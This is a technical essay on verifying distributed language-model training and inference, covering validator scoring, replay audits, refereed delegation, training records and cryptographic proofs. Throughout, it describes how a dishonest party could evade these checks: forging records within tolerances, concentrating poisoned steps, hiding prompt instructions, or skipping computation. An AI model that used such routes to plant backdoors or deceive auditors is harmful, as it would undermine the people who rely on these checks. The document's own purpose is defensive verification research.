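Several groups have trained language models on machines with different owners, linked by ordinary internet connections. Their main problem was slow communication. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution. Each contributor trains alone for a number of steps, 30 in *Covenant-72B*, and then sends the difference between its starting and final weights. Compression made these updates more than 146 times smaller. A round took 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication.

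Lidin and colleagues compare their run with two earlier ones that admitted only approved participants, INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters) and Psyche Consilience (40 billion). *INTELLECT-2* (2025) applied decentralised training to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts. Outsiders could join the main training stage of Covenant-72B and of Pluralis-8B, the model that *Agora* describes.

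| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training text | 1 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
| Contributors | Up to 14 nodes at once | At least 70 identities, 16.9 counted per round on average | 330 nodes |
| Who could join | Approved participants | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone the admission service accepted |
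| Merging | Periodic averaging | Selection by score, scaling, then averaging | Averaging a small part of the weights among machines with the same layers |

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes. Participation in Covenant-72B was open, but each contributor was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are expensive data-centre hardware. Pluralis-8B ran mainly on consumer graphics cards.

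Covenant-72B had the most developed defence against bad contributions. The run used the Bittensor network, where a validator measured the model's error on a few batches of text before and after applying each sampled update. Contributors were assigned data, and they received a negative score if their update helped more on other text than on the assigned text, which discouraged copying. The validator also checked whether contributors were active and had the current model, and kept a long-term ranking so that one lucky or unlucky test did not decide the outcome.

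On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round and the validator accepted 16.9 of them, with a limit of 20 per round. The system then scaled each update relative to the median size, so that nobody could dominate by sending a huge one. If a round has 17 updates of similar size, each has about 6 per cent of the influence, although one operator could have a larger share by holding several identities.

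This scoring detects useless or destructive updates but, like the merging rules, can miss poisoned ones. An update trained partly on poisoned documents might still lower the error on ordinary text and get a good score.

The validator could also overrule every contributor, because it decided whose updates counted. Bittensor has its own voting system for validators, but contributors had no vote on individual updates. The organisers also kept control of the training settings, extending the learning schedule when fewer people took part than expected and later reducing the size of each merged step when progress slowed. After the shared run, they fine-tuned the chat version offline, so the open scoring process did not cover a stage in which an insider could easily plant a backdoor.

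The Pluralis-8B run split the model into seven groups of layers, and each contributor's machine held only one group. *Agora* says that no single party ever possesses all the weights, but Pluralis, the company behind the run, appears to be an exception because it hosted the services that saved checkpoints and monitored training. Its admission service also checked the software on each machine and assigned the machine to a group of layers. The run coped with 669 arrivals and 607 departures over 40 days, which is good evidence that it could survive unreliable machines. Deliberate deception is much harder to survive, especially since a dishonest machine in such a system can alter the intermediate results it passes on as well as the weights it averages.

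Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest training run of its kind, but MPost's *0G Labs Reports 107B Decentralized AI Breakthrough* (2026) reports 0G Labs' claim to have trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025. The announcement does not explain who could join or how the company checked contributions, so it offers little evidence about resistance to manipulation.

A, B, C and D could use the Covenant-72B test without giving one validator control. Each party would score every update on private test text, and the group would use the average of the two middle scores, so D could not exclude C's updates by itself. But if only C has texts in a particular language, the other three may honestly score its updates as worthless, so the group should agree in advance on test text that represents everyone's data.

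## Checking a run by repeating parts of it

The run specification allows only one correct result for each step. If A, B, C and D pool their text, another party can replay a step that D reports and compare the results, instead of judging whether the update looks honest. The checker has to see the data and the weights.

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, an early version of this method for neural networks. The trainer saves checkpoints during the run and lists the examples in each batch. The verifier repeats some of the stretches between checkpoints and measures how far its weights are from the trainer's. Different machines round differently, even when the trainer is honest, so the verifier accepts any distance below a set tolerance. Arun and colleagues explain that the verifier concentrates on the stretches where the weights moved furthest, because honest training usually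 moves them in small steps.

The tolerance proved to be a weakness. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that other researchers had shown by 2023 how to forge records that pass the check. A forger can pass without reproducing the training, as long as each checked stretch ends close enough to what a replay would give. Checking the biggest moves is also predictable, so D can compute those stretches honestly and forge the ones with smaller moves. Choosing the steps at random solves the second problem, but the tolerance is harder to deal with.

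### How many steps to repeat

If D forges k steps and the others replay each step with probability p, they catch at least one forged step with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1 per cent, they have a 1 per cent chance of catching a single forged step, a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 100 and a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one of 459. In a run of 100,000 steps, 459 is less than half a per cent. Replaying about 1,000 steps is therefore enough to catch a party that regularly skips work or feeds unapproved text into the run for days.

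Replaying a random sample of steps is a poor defence against cheating confined to a few steps. D could train a poisoned model in private and claim that step 60,000 produced its weights. This one false entry replaces the whole model, and the random sample misses it 99 times in 100. The parties can make the swap harder by recording how far the weights move at every step and replaying every unusually large move as well as the random sample. D then has to spread the change over many ordinary-looking steps. However, a small number of poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, and the steps that use them may look ordinary too.

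If only one party is dishonest, a second party can repeat every step instead of a sample. This doubles the computing but catches every altered step. A sensible compromise is to sample the long main stage of training and repeat the later stages in full, since these are usually much shorter.

### Settling a disagreement

Suppose A and D both run the whole training, finish with different hashes, and accuse each other of being wrong. B could find out which of them is wrong by repeating the run, but that takes as much computing as the training. Refereed delegation lets a referee with very little computing power settle the dispute. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed it for ordinary computer programs, and Arun and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in their system, Verde.

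The referee first looks for the step where the two runs diverge. In a run of a million steps, A and D agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one. The referee asks both for the hash of the state at step 500,000. If the hashes match, the runs diverge in the second half, and if not, in the first half. Each question halves the range, so after about 20 questions the referee has found a single step where A and D agree on the starting state but disagree on the result.

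Hashing the state after every step would be slow, so Arun and colleagues use fewer rounds with more hashes in each. Suppose each trainer saves 100 checkpoints, one every 10,000 steps, and sends the referee all 100 hashes. The referee finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ. A and D repeat only the 10,000 steps before it, taking a hash every 100 steps. They then repeat the 100 steps before the first mismatch, taking a hash after each. In total they repeat 10,100 steps, about 1 per cent of the run. With 20 checkpoints in each round they would repeat about 5 per cent but need only a fifth of the storage. For a model with eight billion parameters, 100 copies of the weights alone take about 3.2 terabytes.

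One training step of a large model is still too much work for a small referee, so Verde narrows the dispute to a single operation, such as one multiplication of two matrices. A and D list every operation in the step in an agreed order, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The checkpoint hash is the Merkle root of this list, so neither can change its account once the search has begun. The referee then finds the first entry on which the two lists differ:

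- If the trainers performed different operations, the referee checks which one the agreed architecture requires.
- If they used different inputs, the referee traces the input back to its source, which both trainers have already agreed on. Only the honest trainer can show that its input came from there.
- If they used the same inputs and got different outputs, the referee performs the operation and sees who is right.

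A single operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. In the running example, this is little enough that all four parties can recompute the operation without appointing a referee, and three matching signatures settle the dispute. If the parties adopt Srivastava and colleagues' rule that a trainer who misses the deadline fails the audit, D cannot escape by refusing to answer. An auditor who makes a false accusation also loses, because the search leads to a step that anyone can check.

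Verde needs at least one honest trainer, so tolerating f dishonest parties requires f + 1 parties to each train the whole model. Tolerating even one therefore doubles the computation. Arun and colleagues add that trainers who rent machines in the same data centre may suffer the same fault.

### Why honest machines disagree

The search for a disputed step works only if honest parties get the same result down to the last bit. Otherwise A and B could both follow the specification and still accuse each other. Their results can differ because rounding makes a long sum depend on the order of the additions.

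*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) examines what determines that order on Nvidia's GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The circuits that multiply matrices add products in groups, whose size differs between chip generations. The software divides a large multiplication into tiles and sets the order in which their results are added. This order depends on the software version, number format and batch size. Chips also use their own approximations for functions such as exponentials.

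Cankaya ran language models with unmodified software and got identical results whenever the chip model, software, number format, batch size and division of work among chips stayed the same. Two cards of the same model, rented from different cloud companies, also produced identical results. Results varied only with a routine for compressed weights that lets many threads add to the same total as soon as each is ready. The order of the additions then depends on small delays inside the chip and changes from run to run.

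The simplest solution is therefore for the four parties to name one chip model, one set of software and one division of the work in the run specification. Cankaya tested inference, the use of a finished model, but Liu and Sharma found that a short training run was also reproducible to the last bit on the same hardware. The disadvantage is that everyone then depends on the same supplier, so a flaw in the chip would affect the original run and every replay in the same way.

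### Making the results match

Parties with different chips have four options.

RepOps, the software library that accompanies Verde, fixes the order of operations. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum. RepOps computes different entries in parallel but adds the terms within each entry in a fixed order. This slows the chip down because it can no longer compute parts of a single sum in parallel. RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers and one GPU at a time, while large runs usually use numbers with fewer bits and many GPUs.

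The trainer and the auditor can compute with more digits than they need, then round. This removes most small differences, but not when the two results fall on opposite sides of a halfway point. If they round to two decimal places, the trainer's 0.12501 becomes 0.13, while the auditor's 0.12499 becomes 0.12. In the method of Srivastava and colleagues, the trainer records that it rounded up, and the auditor then rounds up too. Copying every rounding direction would create new errors. If the trainer rounded 0.12001 down to 0.12, an auditor with 0.11999 who also rounded down would get 0.11. The trainer therefore records a direction only for values close to a halfway point.

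With this method, three different Nvidia GPUs produced identical models. The auditor needed the trainer's record for only 20 to 25 values per step, but the trainer had to log millions because it could not tell which ones the auditor would need.

These shared decisions give a dishonest trainer some choice. If D knows which chip the auditor uses, it can find the 20 or so values near a halfway point, try rounding each one up or down, and keep the result it likes best out of about a million for that step. Every candidate still comes from the agreed data and settings, so D cannot use this to plant a backdoor of its choice. Srivastava and colleagues also found that rounding differences changed the model much less than a different data order did. Their analysis assumes that the auditor copies a decision only where its own value is near the halfway point, so the auditing software should check this.

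The checking party can model the other party's chip exactly. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces every rounding decision of several Nvidia GPUs. It imitates the grouping of products, the order in which the software adds tiles, and the chip's approximations, using a 4-gigabyte table of every possible result for one exponential function. Cankaya validated it on a full pass through a four-billion-parameter language model. The party that ran the model only has to report its hardware, software and settings, including the batch size. The rounding errors are evidence of which chip and program it used, because a different chip or program would have produced different errors. The method has not yet been shown to work for training, and emulating a GPU on an ordinary processor is probably too slow for more than spot checks.

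Finally, they can accept mismatches within a tolerance. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much results from honest machines differ and rejects any larger mismatch.

| Method | Measured cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order (Arun and colleagues) | 67% more time on an A100 GPU and 374% more on an older T4 | Training a model with 1 billion parameters |
| Shared rounding decisions (Srivastava and colleagues) | 20–40% more time for the trainer and 30–70% for the auditor; records of 18–20 MB per step for the language model and 91–96 MB for the image classifier | Fine-tuning a language model with 117 million parameters; training an image classifier with 23 million |
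| Exact modelling (Cankaya) | Almost nothing for the party that runs the model | Inference with a model of 4 billion parameters |
| Tolerance band (Su and colleagues) | 14.3% more computing, including the replay of 5% of the run | Fine-tuning 25 million parameters of a model with 4 billion |

These figures come from different models and machines, so they are only roughly comparable. Software that produces the same result for any batch size is another partial remedy. Cankaya cites one version that ran about 20 per cent slower, and a report in which the Chinese company DeepSeek claims very little slowdown.

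### What a tolerance lets through

Proof-of-learning measures a single overall distance between two sets of weights. Suppose rounding in an honest run moves each of a million weights by 0.001. The distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, is 1. D could produce the same distance by moving one weight by 1, a thousand times the rounding difference, and leaving all the others exactly right.

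OVIG uses a finer test. The trainer saves its state at regular intervals and commits to the whole series. Public randomness then selects some intervals, and each member of a committee repeats them from the trainer's saved starting state. The member computes the gradient, the direction in which one more batch would push the weights, at both its own end state and the trainer's. It then ranks the differences between the two gradients and compares them with a limit at each of about two dozen percentiles, so that a few large differences are caught even when most are small.

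Su and colleagues set the limits by repeating honest training on ten types of GPU and tripling the largest differences they recorded. Even before they tripled the differences, the test rejected at most 0.43 per cent of honest steps. When they applied limits from one data set to training on another, it rejected up to 1.1 per cent. They also tried four kinds of cheating: dropping a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing with fewer digits and altering a small part of the input. The test caught all four in every interval it examined.

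A harder test used an attacker who knew the limits. The attacker chose the 100 answers that the model got right by the narrowest margins. Over 100 training steps, it pushed the model towards the second-best answers as hard as the check would allow. The table shows how many of the 100 answers the attacker changed when the verifier measured only the overall distance.

| Steps in each replayed interval | BERT (text classifier) | Qwen3-4B (language model) | ResNet (image classifier) |
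|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

Under OVIG's limits, the attacker changed none of them. These targets were unusually easy, so the high figures exaggerate what D could do to an answer the model gives with high confidence. The easy targets also make OVIG's result more impressive. In a separate run without any check, the attacker changed all ten chosen answers of the image classifier, but the classifier's accuracy fell only from 93.14 to 93.06 per cent, so ordinary evaluation would have missed the attack.

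Small deviations can still add up under OVIG, because each replay starts from the trainer's own saved state. D can push the same way at every step, whereas honest rounding errors tend to cancel over time. On Qwen3-4B, the permitted push closed a median of about 0.0014 per cent of the gap between the right answer and the target. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of steps, it would close about 14 per cent over a million steps. This crude extrapolation suggests that longer runs should have tighter limits.

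The interval length also affects how much storage is needed. For a modelled run of a million steps, saving the trained weights at every step would take about 91 tebibytes, while saving them every 2,000 steps would take 46 gibibytes. With a committee of five, replaying 5 per cent of these longer intervals adds 14.3 per cent to the computing, and replaying 1 per cent adds 3.1 per cent. These figures assume an optimiser with no state to save, so most language model training would need more storage.

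At that setting, the run has 500 intervals and the committee replays 25. If D alters only one interval, the committee misses it 95 per cent of the time. OVIG's perfect detection rate applies only to the intervals that the committee replays. For the rest, it relies on a deposit that the trainer loses if caught. Su and colleagues calculate this deposit at about $493 when the committee replays 5 per cent of the run and $2,436 when it replays 1 per cent. These sums may be enough when a company pays a stranger to fine-tune a model, but not among rival states. OVIG also needs an honest majority on the committee, which A, B and C would provide when D is the trainer.

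### A record made during training

OVIG and Verde require other parties to repeat some of the work on their own machines. Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (September 2026) moves the replay to the trainer. A recording program runs beside the training program, writes an entry for every step and immediately replays about 1 per cent of the steps. The verifier only has to check the record, which one core of an ordinary processor can do as the record arrives.

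Each entry contains a hash of the batch and short fingerprints of the weights and optimiser state before and after the step. It also contains the hash of the previous entry and a signature made with a key that the program uses only once, so D cannot rewrite or reorder old entries. The program uses a hash of the finished entry to decide whether to replay the step, so D has to commit to a result before learning whether it will be checked.

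To avoid hashing billions of weights at every step, the program first reduces them to a sketch. It multiplies each matrix of weights by a fixed random matrix with fewer columns, which turns each row of weights into a few weighted sums. For example, a sketch might reduce a row of three weights to one sum, w₁ + 2w₂ + 3w₃. Changing only one weight changes the sum, so to hide a change, D has to alter at least two weights, such as by raising w₁ by 2 and lowering w₂ by 1. With m random sums per row, a hidden change must alter at least m + 1 weights in that row.

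When the program replays a step, it compares the sketches, the complete optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight. Liu and Sharma prove that k forged steps escape with a probability of at most

(1 − p × g/N)^k

leaving aside the negligible chance of breaking the cryptography. Here p is the probability of replay, N is the number of weights in the model and g is the smallest number of weights that a hidden change must alter. Suppose g is 200 and N is two billion. With p at 1 per cent, the guaranteed chance of catching one forged step is one in a billion. Even for 100,000 forged steps it is only 0.01 per cent, so the proof guarantees almost nothing for a model of this size.

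This worst case applies to someone who edits the weights directly and hides the edit from the sketch. Training on undeclared text normally changes the optimiser state too. The program compares that state in full, so each such step has the usual 1 per cent chance of being detected.

The experiments are more encouraging than the proof. Liu and Sharma added, removed or replaced training text for a model with 100 million parameters. By replaying 1 per cent of the steps, they almost always detected changes that were large enough, according to earlier research, to poison a model. An older method, which looks for signs that the model has memorised its declared data, could not reliably detect added text. However, Liu and Sharma spread the changes evenly over the run. The sampling formula suggests that D would usually escape detection if it concentrated the same text in a few steps.

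The researchers also tried to defeat the sketch. They started from an honestly trained model and searched for weights that would change its answers to chosen texts without changing the sketch or the model's other answers. The sketch exposed every set of altered weights they report, even when they restricted the search to changes it should not have detected.

The tests covered models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the reference run, which split a model of 2.02 billion parameters between two GPUs, recording and replay increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. This overhead is far smaller than that of a second full run, but large training runs use thousands of GPUs.

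B can also use the record to learn about the data without D publishing it. The record contains a fingerprint of every short sequence of tokens, so B can compute the fingerprints of its test questions and check whether any of the questions appeared in training. This check finds only exact matches, so D could evade it by rewording the questions. The record fixes the training program and its size as well, because D could otherwise hide training text inside the program.

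The scheme has four main assumptions:

- The verifier has the starting weights and optimiser state.
- The hashes and signatures are secure.
- Each run uses a fresh random number and an abandoned run counts as a failure, so D cannot keep restarting until the sample misses its forgery.
- D cannot imitate or alter the part of the recording program that holds the keys, a disguised piece of code on a machine that D controls.

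The last assumption is the weakest. Liu and Sharma tested it by giving an AI coding agent eight hours to forge a record. The agent failed, but they did not commission a full professional audit, and a state could spend much longer trying.

A, B and C could avoid relying on this code by replaying the selected steps on their own machines. For the model with two billion parameters, the weights and optimiser state take about 24 gigabytes. Checking 1 per cent of a run of 100,000 steps would mean sending 1,000 of these states, or 24 terabytes. That is feasible between data centres, but it would reveal the weights and the data for those steps to the other parties.

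### Checking text that other machines generate

In reinforcement learning, the model also writes the answers it learns from, and these records of training steps do not cover that work. Writing the answers takes a lot of computing, so the parties may want to use machines they do not control. The operator of one of those machines could use a model that needs less computing, or add a hidden instruction to the prompt, and return answers that teach the shared model something nobody agreed to.

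*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) can detect both substitutions. The machine sends a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values along with the text. The verifier runs the agreed model on the same prompt and answer and compares the fingerprints, which is much faster than generating the answer from scratch. The fingerprint tolerates rounding differences between types of GPU. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or number format with no false alarms. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 gigabytes per billion tokens.

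D could still generate ten answers with the right model and submit only the one that favours its products, and that answer would have a valid fingerprint. To prevent this, the parties can derive the random numbers for each answer from their shared seed, so that each prompt has only one correct answer. The verifier then has to check the choice of every token, and a tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. For this check, the parties therefore need identical arithmetic, which TOPLOC does not otherwise require.

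## Proving a computation without repeating it

To check a step by replay, a party has to repeat it and see the weights and data. A cryptographic proof can avoid both. D does the work and attaches a proof, and A, B and C check the proof with much less computing than the work itself took. With the right kind of proof, they learn nothing about D's inputs. But D has to do many times more work than the computation alone requires.

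### Checking a matrix product

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check such a product that is faster than any known way of computing it. Suppose D claims that X times W equals Y, where semicolons separate the rows:

X = [1 2; 3 4], W = [5 6; 7 8], Y = [19 22; 43 51]

The last entry should be 50. To test the claim, A picks a random pair of numbers r and compares X(Wr) with Yr. With r = (1, 1), Wr is (11, 15) and X(Wr) is (41, 93), but Yr is (41, 94), so A catches the error. With r = (1, 0), both sides give (19, 43) and A misses the error.

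In this example, the test misses the error only when the second entry of r is 0. If A draws each entry at random from the integers 0 to 100, the chance of that is 1 in 101. For any wrong Y, the chance of a miss is at most 1 in 101, because some entry of r has at most one value that cancels the error once the other entries are fixed. D must commit to Y before learning r, or it could choose an error that cancels.

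Multiplying two n × n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications, while the test takes 3n². For n = 6,000, the usual way takes 216 billion multiplications and the test takes 108 million, which is 2,000 times fewer.

The test still requires A to read all of X, Y and the weights W. It also requires exact arithmetic, since rounding would make the two sides differ even when D is honest.

### The sum-check protocol

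The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan developed, lets A check a huge sum by evaluating a polynomial at one point. Take

g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy

and suppose D claims that its values add up to 11 over the four combinations of x and y in which each is 0 or 1. The values are 0, 2, 3 and 6, so the claim is true. A could easily add four numbers, but with 30 variables there would be about a billion.

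1. D adds up over y only and sends the result, g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 5x + 3. A checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11.
2. A picks a random value for x, say 4. D's line gives 23 there, so D now has to show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 23.
3. D sends g(4, y) = 7y + 8. A checks that 8 + 15 = 23.
4. A picks a random y, say 5. The line gives 43. A computes g(4, 5) = 8 + 15 + 20 = 43 and accepts.

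Suppose D had claimed a total of 12. It would have to send a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, such as 6x + 3. At x = 4 this gives 27 instead of 23, so D has to defend another false claim in the next round. Two different lines meet at most once, so D avoids this only if A happens to pick the point where they meet, which here is x = 0.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, gives the general bound. If g has n variables and degree at most d in each, and A draws from a set of |F| numbers, a false claim survives with probability at most

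nd/|F|

Solberg's system, Sable, makes these draws from a set of about 2¹²⁴ numbers. With 30 variables and degree 3, the probability is at most 90 in 2¹²⁴, and the protocol takes only 30 rounds.

### Turning a network layer into a sum

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input X by its weights W. Each entry of the result is a sum:

Yᵢⱼ = Σₖ Xᵢₖ Wₖⱼ

To apply sum-check, D treats each matrix as a polynomial that gives the entries when the row and column numbers are 0 or 1. For the correct product above, these are

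X(i, k) = 1 + 2i + k

W(k, j) = 5 + 2k + j

Y(i, j) = 19 + 24i + 3j + 4ij

The polynomials also have values at other points, where a single wrong entry shows up almost everywhere. A picks i = 2 and j = 3. The correct Y gives 100 there, while the version with 51 in the corner gives 106. If the product is right, Y(2, 3) must equal

X(2, 0) W(0, 3) + X(2, 1) W(1, 3) = 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100

D now applies sum-check to this sum. It sends the polynomial (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 2k² + 18k + 40, and A checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 100. A then picks k = 4, where the polynomial equals 144. To confirm this, A needs only X(2, 4) = 9 and W(4, 3) = 16, whose product is 144.

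The value of W comes from D's commitment to the weights. X is the output of the previous layer, so D proves its value in the same way. The proof works backwards through the network until it reaches the prompt, which A already has.

### Fixing the weights and hiding them

For this to work, D's commitment must let D reveal one value of the polynomial and prove it correct. Sable does this by encoding the weights into a list twice as long, in which every entry depends on many weights. D publishes a Merkle root of the list. A false value would conflict with many entries, so the checker examines some at random.

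D also needs to produce a proof that anyone can check later, without A picking numbers during the proof. The Fiat–Shamir transform takes the random numbers from a hash of everything D has sent so far. D cannot choose them directly, but it can change its messages and try again in private, so each attempt must have a tiny chance of success. Solberg puts that chance at 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable, so even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is about one in 500 billion.

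A short proof can still leak secrets. A proof is zero-knowledge if someone who knows only that the claim is true could produce messages that look the same, so the messages reveal nothing else. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. According to Solberg, about 19,000 of them reveal enough entries to reconstruct every weight, so the system suits only models whose weights are already public.

Hiding the weights requires extra randomness. Suppose D stores the weights 3 and 8 as the values at x = 0 and x = 1 of the line 3 + 5x. Anyone who sees two other points on the line can recover both weights. D can add r × x(x − 1), where r is a secret random number. This leaves the values at 0 and 1 unchanged, but at x = 2 the checker sees 13 + 2r. In the finite arithmetic described below, 13 + 2r could be any number, so it reveals nothing about the weights.

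Each random number protects only one such opening, so a fixed supply eventually runs out. The commitment in FlashProve, an inference-proof system from Anthropic, lasts for about 16 million requests. The provider must then repeat a preparation of about 39 minutes, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

### Why neural networks are expensive to prove

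Proof systems do arithmetic in a finite field, where whole numbers wrap around to 0 at some prime number p. With p = 101, for example, 60 + 50 is 9. D could exploit this by passing off 9 as the real sum. Sable uses a p of about two billion, and a single sum inside a language model can reach about half a billion. Sable therefore has to prove a bound on every intermediate result as well as the result itself.

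Additions and multiplications fit this arithmetic well, but comparisons do not. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, but a finite field has no negative numbers. With p = 101, for example, −1 is the same as 100. D can replace the single comparison with many operations by splitting the number into binary digits, proving that each digit b is 0 or 1 with the equation b(b − 1) = 0, and proving that the digits represent the original number.

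For exponentials and other curves, D proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. Sable uses about 700 billion table lookups to prove one sequence of 16,384 tokens on a model with 32 billion parameters.

AI models usually use floating-point numbers, which chips round after each operation, and this rounding breaks the equations that sum-check relies on. FlashProve and Sable avoid the problem by converting the model to whole numbers. FlashProve-Next, a later design, allows a tolerance for each operation. A June 2026 proposal for training would instead describe each rounding operation exactly inside the proof, which takes about 90 equations for one multiplication and addition.

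### Inference proofs in late 2026

Early proofs of language models were slow. ZKML took about an hour to prove one use of a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters, and zkLLM took just under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion, according to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

FlashProve, which Anthropic published in early November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, handles a much larger model. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports these figures:

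- The prover handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a data-centre GPU.
- A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 19 MB.
- Checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, and needs no GPU.
- Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long as ordinary serving software took on the same model, and 94 times at the heaviest load.

An older system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's report. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would need about nine seconds. Proving still takes a lot of computation, and the comparison with ordinary serving covers only reading a prompt, as Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. Writing a reply usually takes more GPU time per token than reading a prompt, so the ratio for a full conversation could be lower.

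FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only claims that the soundness theorem covers. The fast C++ verifier has no such guarantee, although it agreed with the Lean version on every test proof. Nobody has formally verified the prover. This is less serious because a sound verifier should reject any bad proof, but a faulty prover could leak the weights. Help Net Security reports that the developers do not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Someone must still check that the Lean statements express the intended claims.

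The four parties would also have to decide which replies to prove. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the most likely next token after a window of text. An optional setting checks every token in a reply. Ticong reports no measurable loss of speed with this setting, but the test for each token is looser. D could also cut a reply short, and the shorter version would still pass.

### Integer models and the replies people receive

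FlashProve proves what the integer version of a model would output. Ordinary serving uses floating-point numbers, which can produce a different token. When the researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the integer model's highest-scoring tokens, none matched at every position.

Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model chose a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. If each token differed independently with a probability of 6.8 per cent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match completely. An honest provider that serves the 16-bit model therefore cannot prove most of its replies exactly.

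A, B, C and D can solve this by agreeing to serve the integer model itself. Solberg wrote serving software that does this for Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B. It generated text slightly faster than a common 8-bit format for a single user, and at 79 per cent of that format's speed for 32 simultaneous users. The integer model was less accurate, with perplexity 8.3 per cent higher than the original's, compared with 0.7 per cent higher for the 8-bit format. Integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

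Sable's proofs cover more of the reply than FlashProve's. They include every generated token, the rule for stopping and the random choices that make replies vary. Those choices depend on a number the client supplies, so D cannot choose the reply it prefers from several valid ones. D could still refuse to answer until it receives a number that leads to a reply it prefers, so the others should count its refusals.

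Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens on one GPU, 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. Attestable, a startup, reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model, but outsiders cannot confirm the speed without its code, which it had not released when FlashProve appeared, according to Infobae. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes Attestable's benchmarks as early results on one H100, with integer arithmetic for matrix multiplications and a limit of about 16,000 tokens.

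FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use part of the network for each token. It hides the weights but not the architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes might leak information about the weights.

A valid proof is also useless if the checker has the wrong commitment. Ticong notes that customers must get the model's identifier from someone other than the provider they are testing. The four parties can take the identifier from their shared record.

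### Proofs that open only random parts

A prover can save work by recording the whole computation and proving only randomly chosen parts of it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies this to ordinary floating-point models. The provider serves the model as usual and records the results of each block of the computation. It then commits to the record, and the commitment determines which blocks and tokens it must prove. Each check starts from the recorded inputs and allows for the rounding error of a single operation, so small differences do not build up from block to block. Across five models, the checks rejected none of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix multiplication.

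This approach no longer guarantees that the whole reply is correct. If bad blocks make up half of the computation, 105 random checks all miss them with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, by the same formula as for replayed steps. A provider that tried 2⁶⁴ different records in private would have only a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of finding one that passes. FlashProve-Next makes 105 checks in each of three groups, or 315 in all.

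With this default setting, however, a provider could skip just under half of the computation or replace just under half of the tokens, and the scheme does not promise to catch it. A stricter threshold requires more checks:

| Share of bad work that triggers the guarantee | Checks per proof | Approximate proving cost, compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95 times |
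| 20% | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

Song chose the default to catch providers that use a cheaper model to save money, which usually makes nearly every block wrong. The default is much less useful against covert influence, because D might run the full computation and then change a single word. Song says the system does not protect against such small changes.

A provider can sometimes skip even a large share of the computation without being caught. In one unusual attack, it sets its internal results for the earlier text to zero from the sixth of 80 layers onwards. This removes about 92 per cent of the computation for that text, but Song estimates that the system might count only about 4 per cent of the work as bad. Nobody has measured how much this would harm the replies.

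If an outside source supplies the random seed after the provider commits, the provider has fewer chances to retry. FlashProve-Next then needs only 153 checks, but with a higher failure probability of about one in a million. The parties' shared random-number protocol could supply this seed.

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token | 32 billion parameters | 0.6 billion parameters |
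| What the proof checks | Chosen tokens from an integer model | The whole reply from an integer model | Random parts of a floating-point computation |
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second | 450 seconds of GPU time for one proof |
| Proof size | 19 MB | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 8 MiB |
| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 threads | 19 seconds on one core | About 10 milliseconds for a proof of that size |
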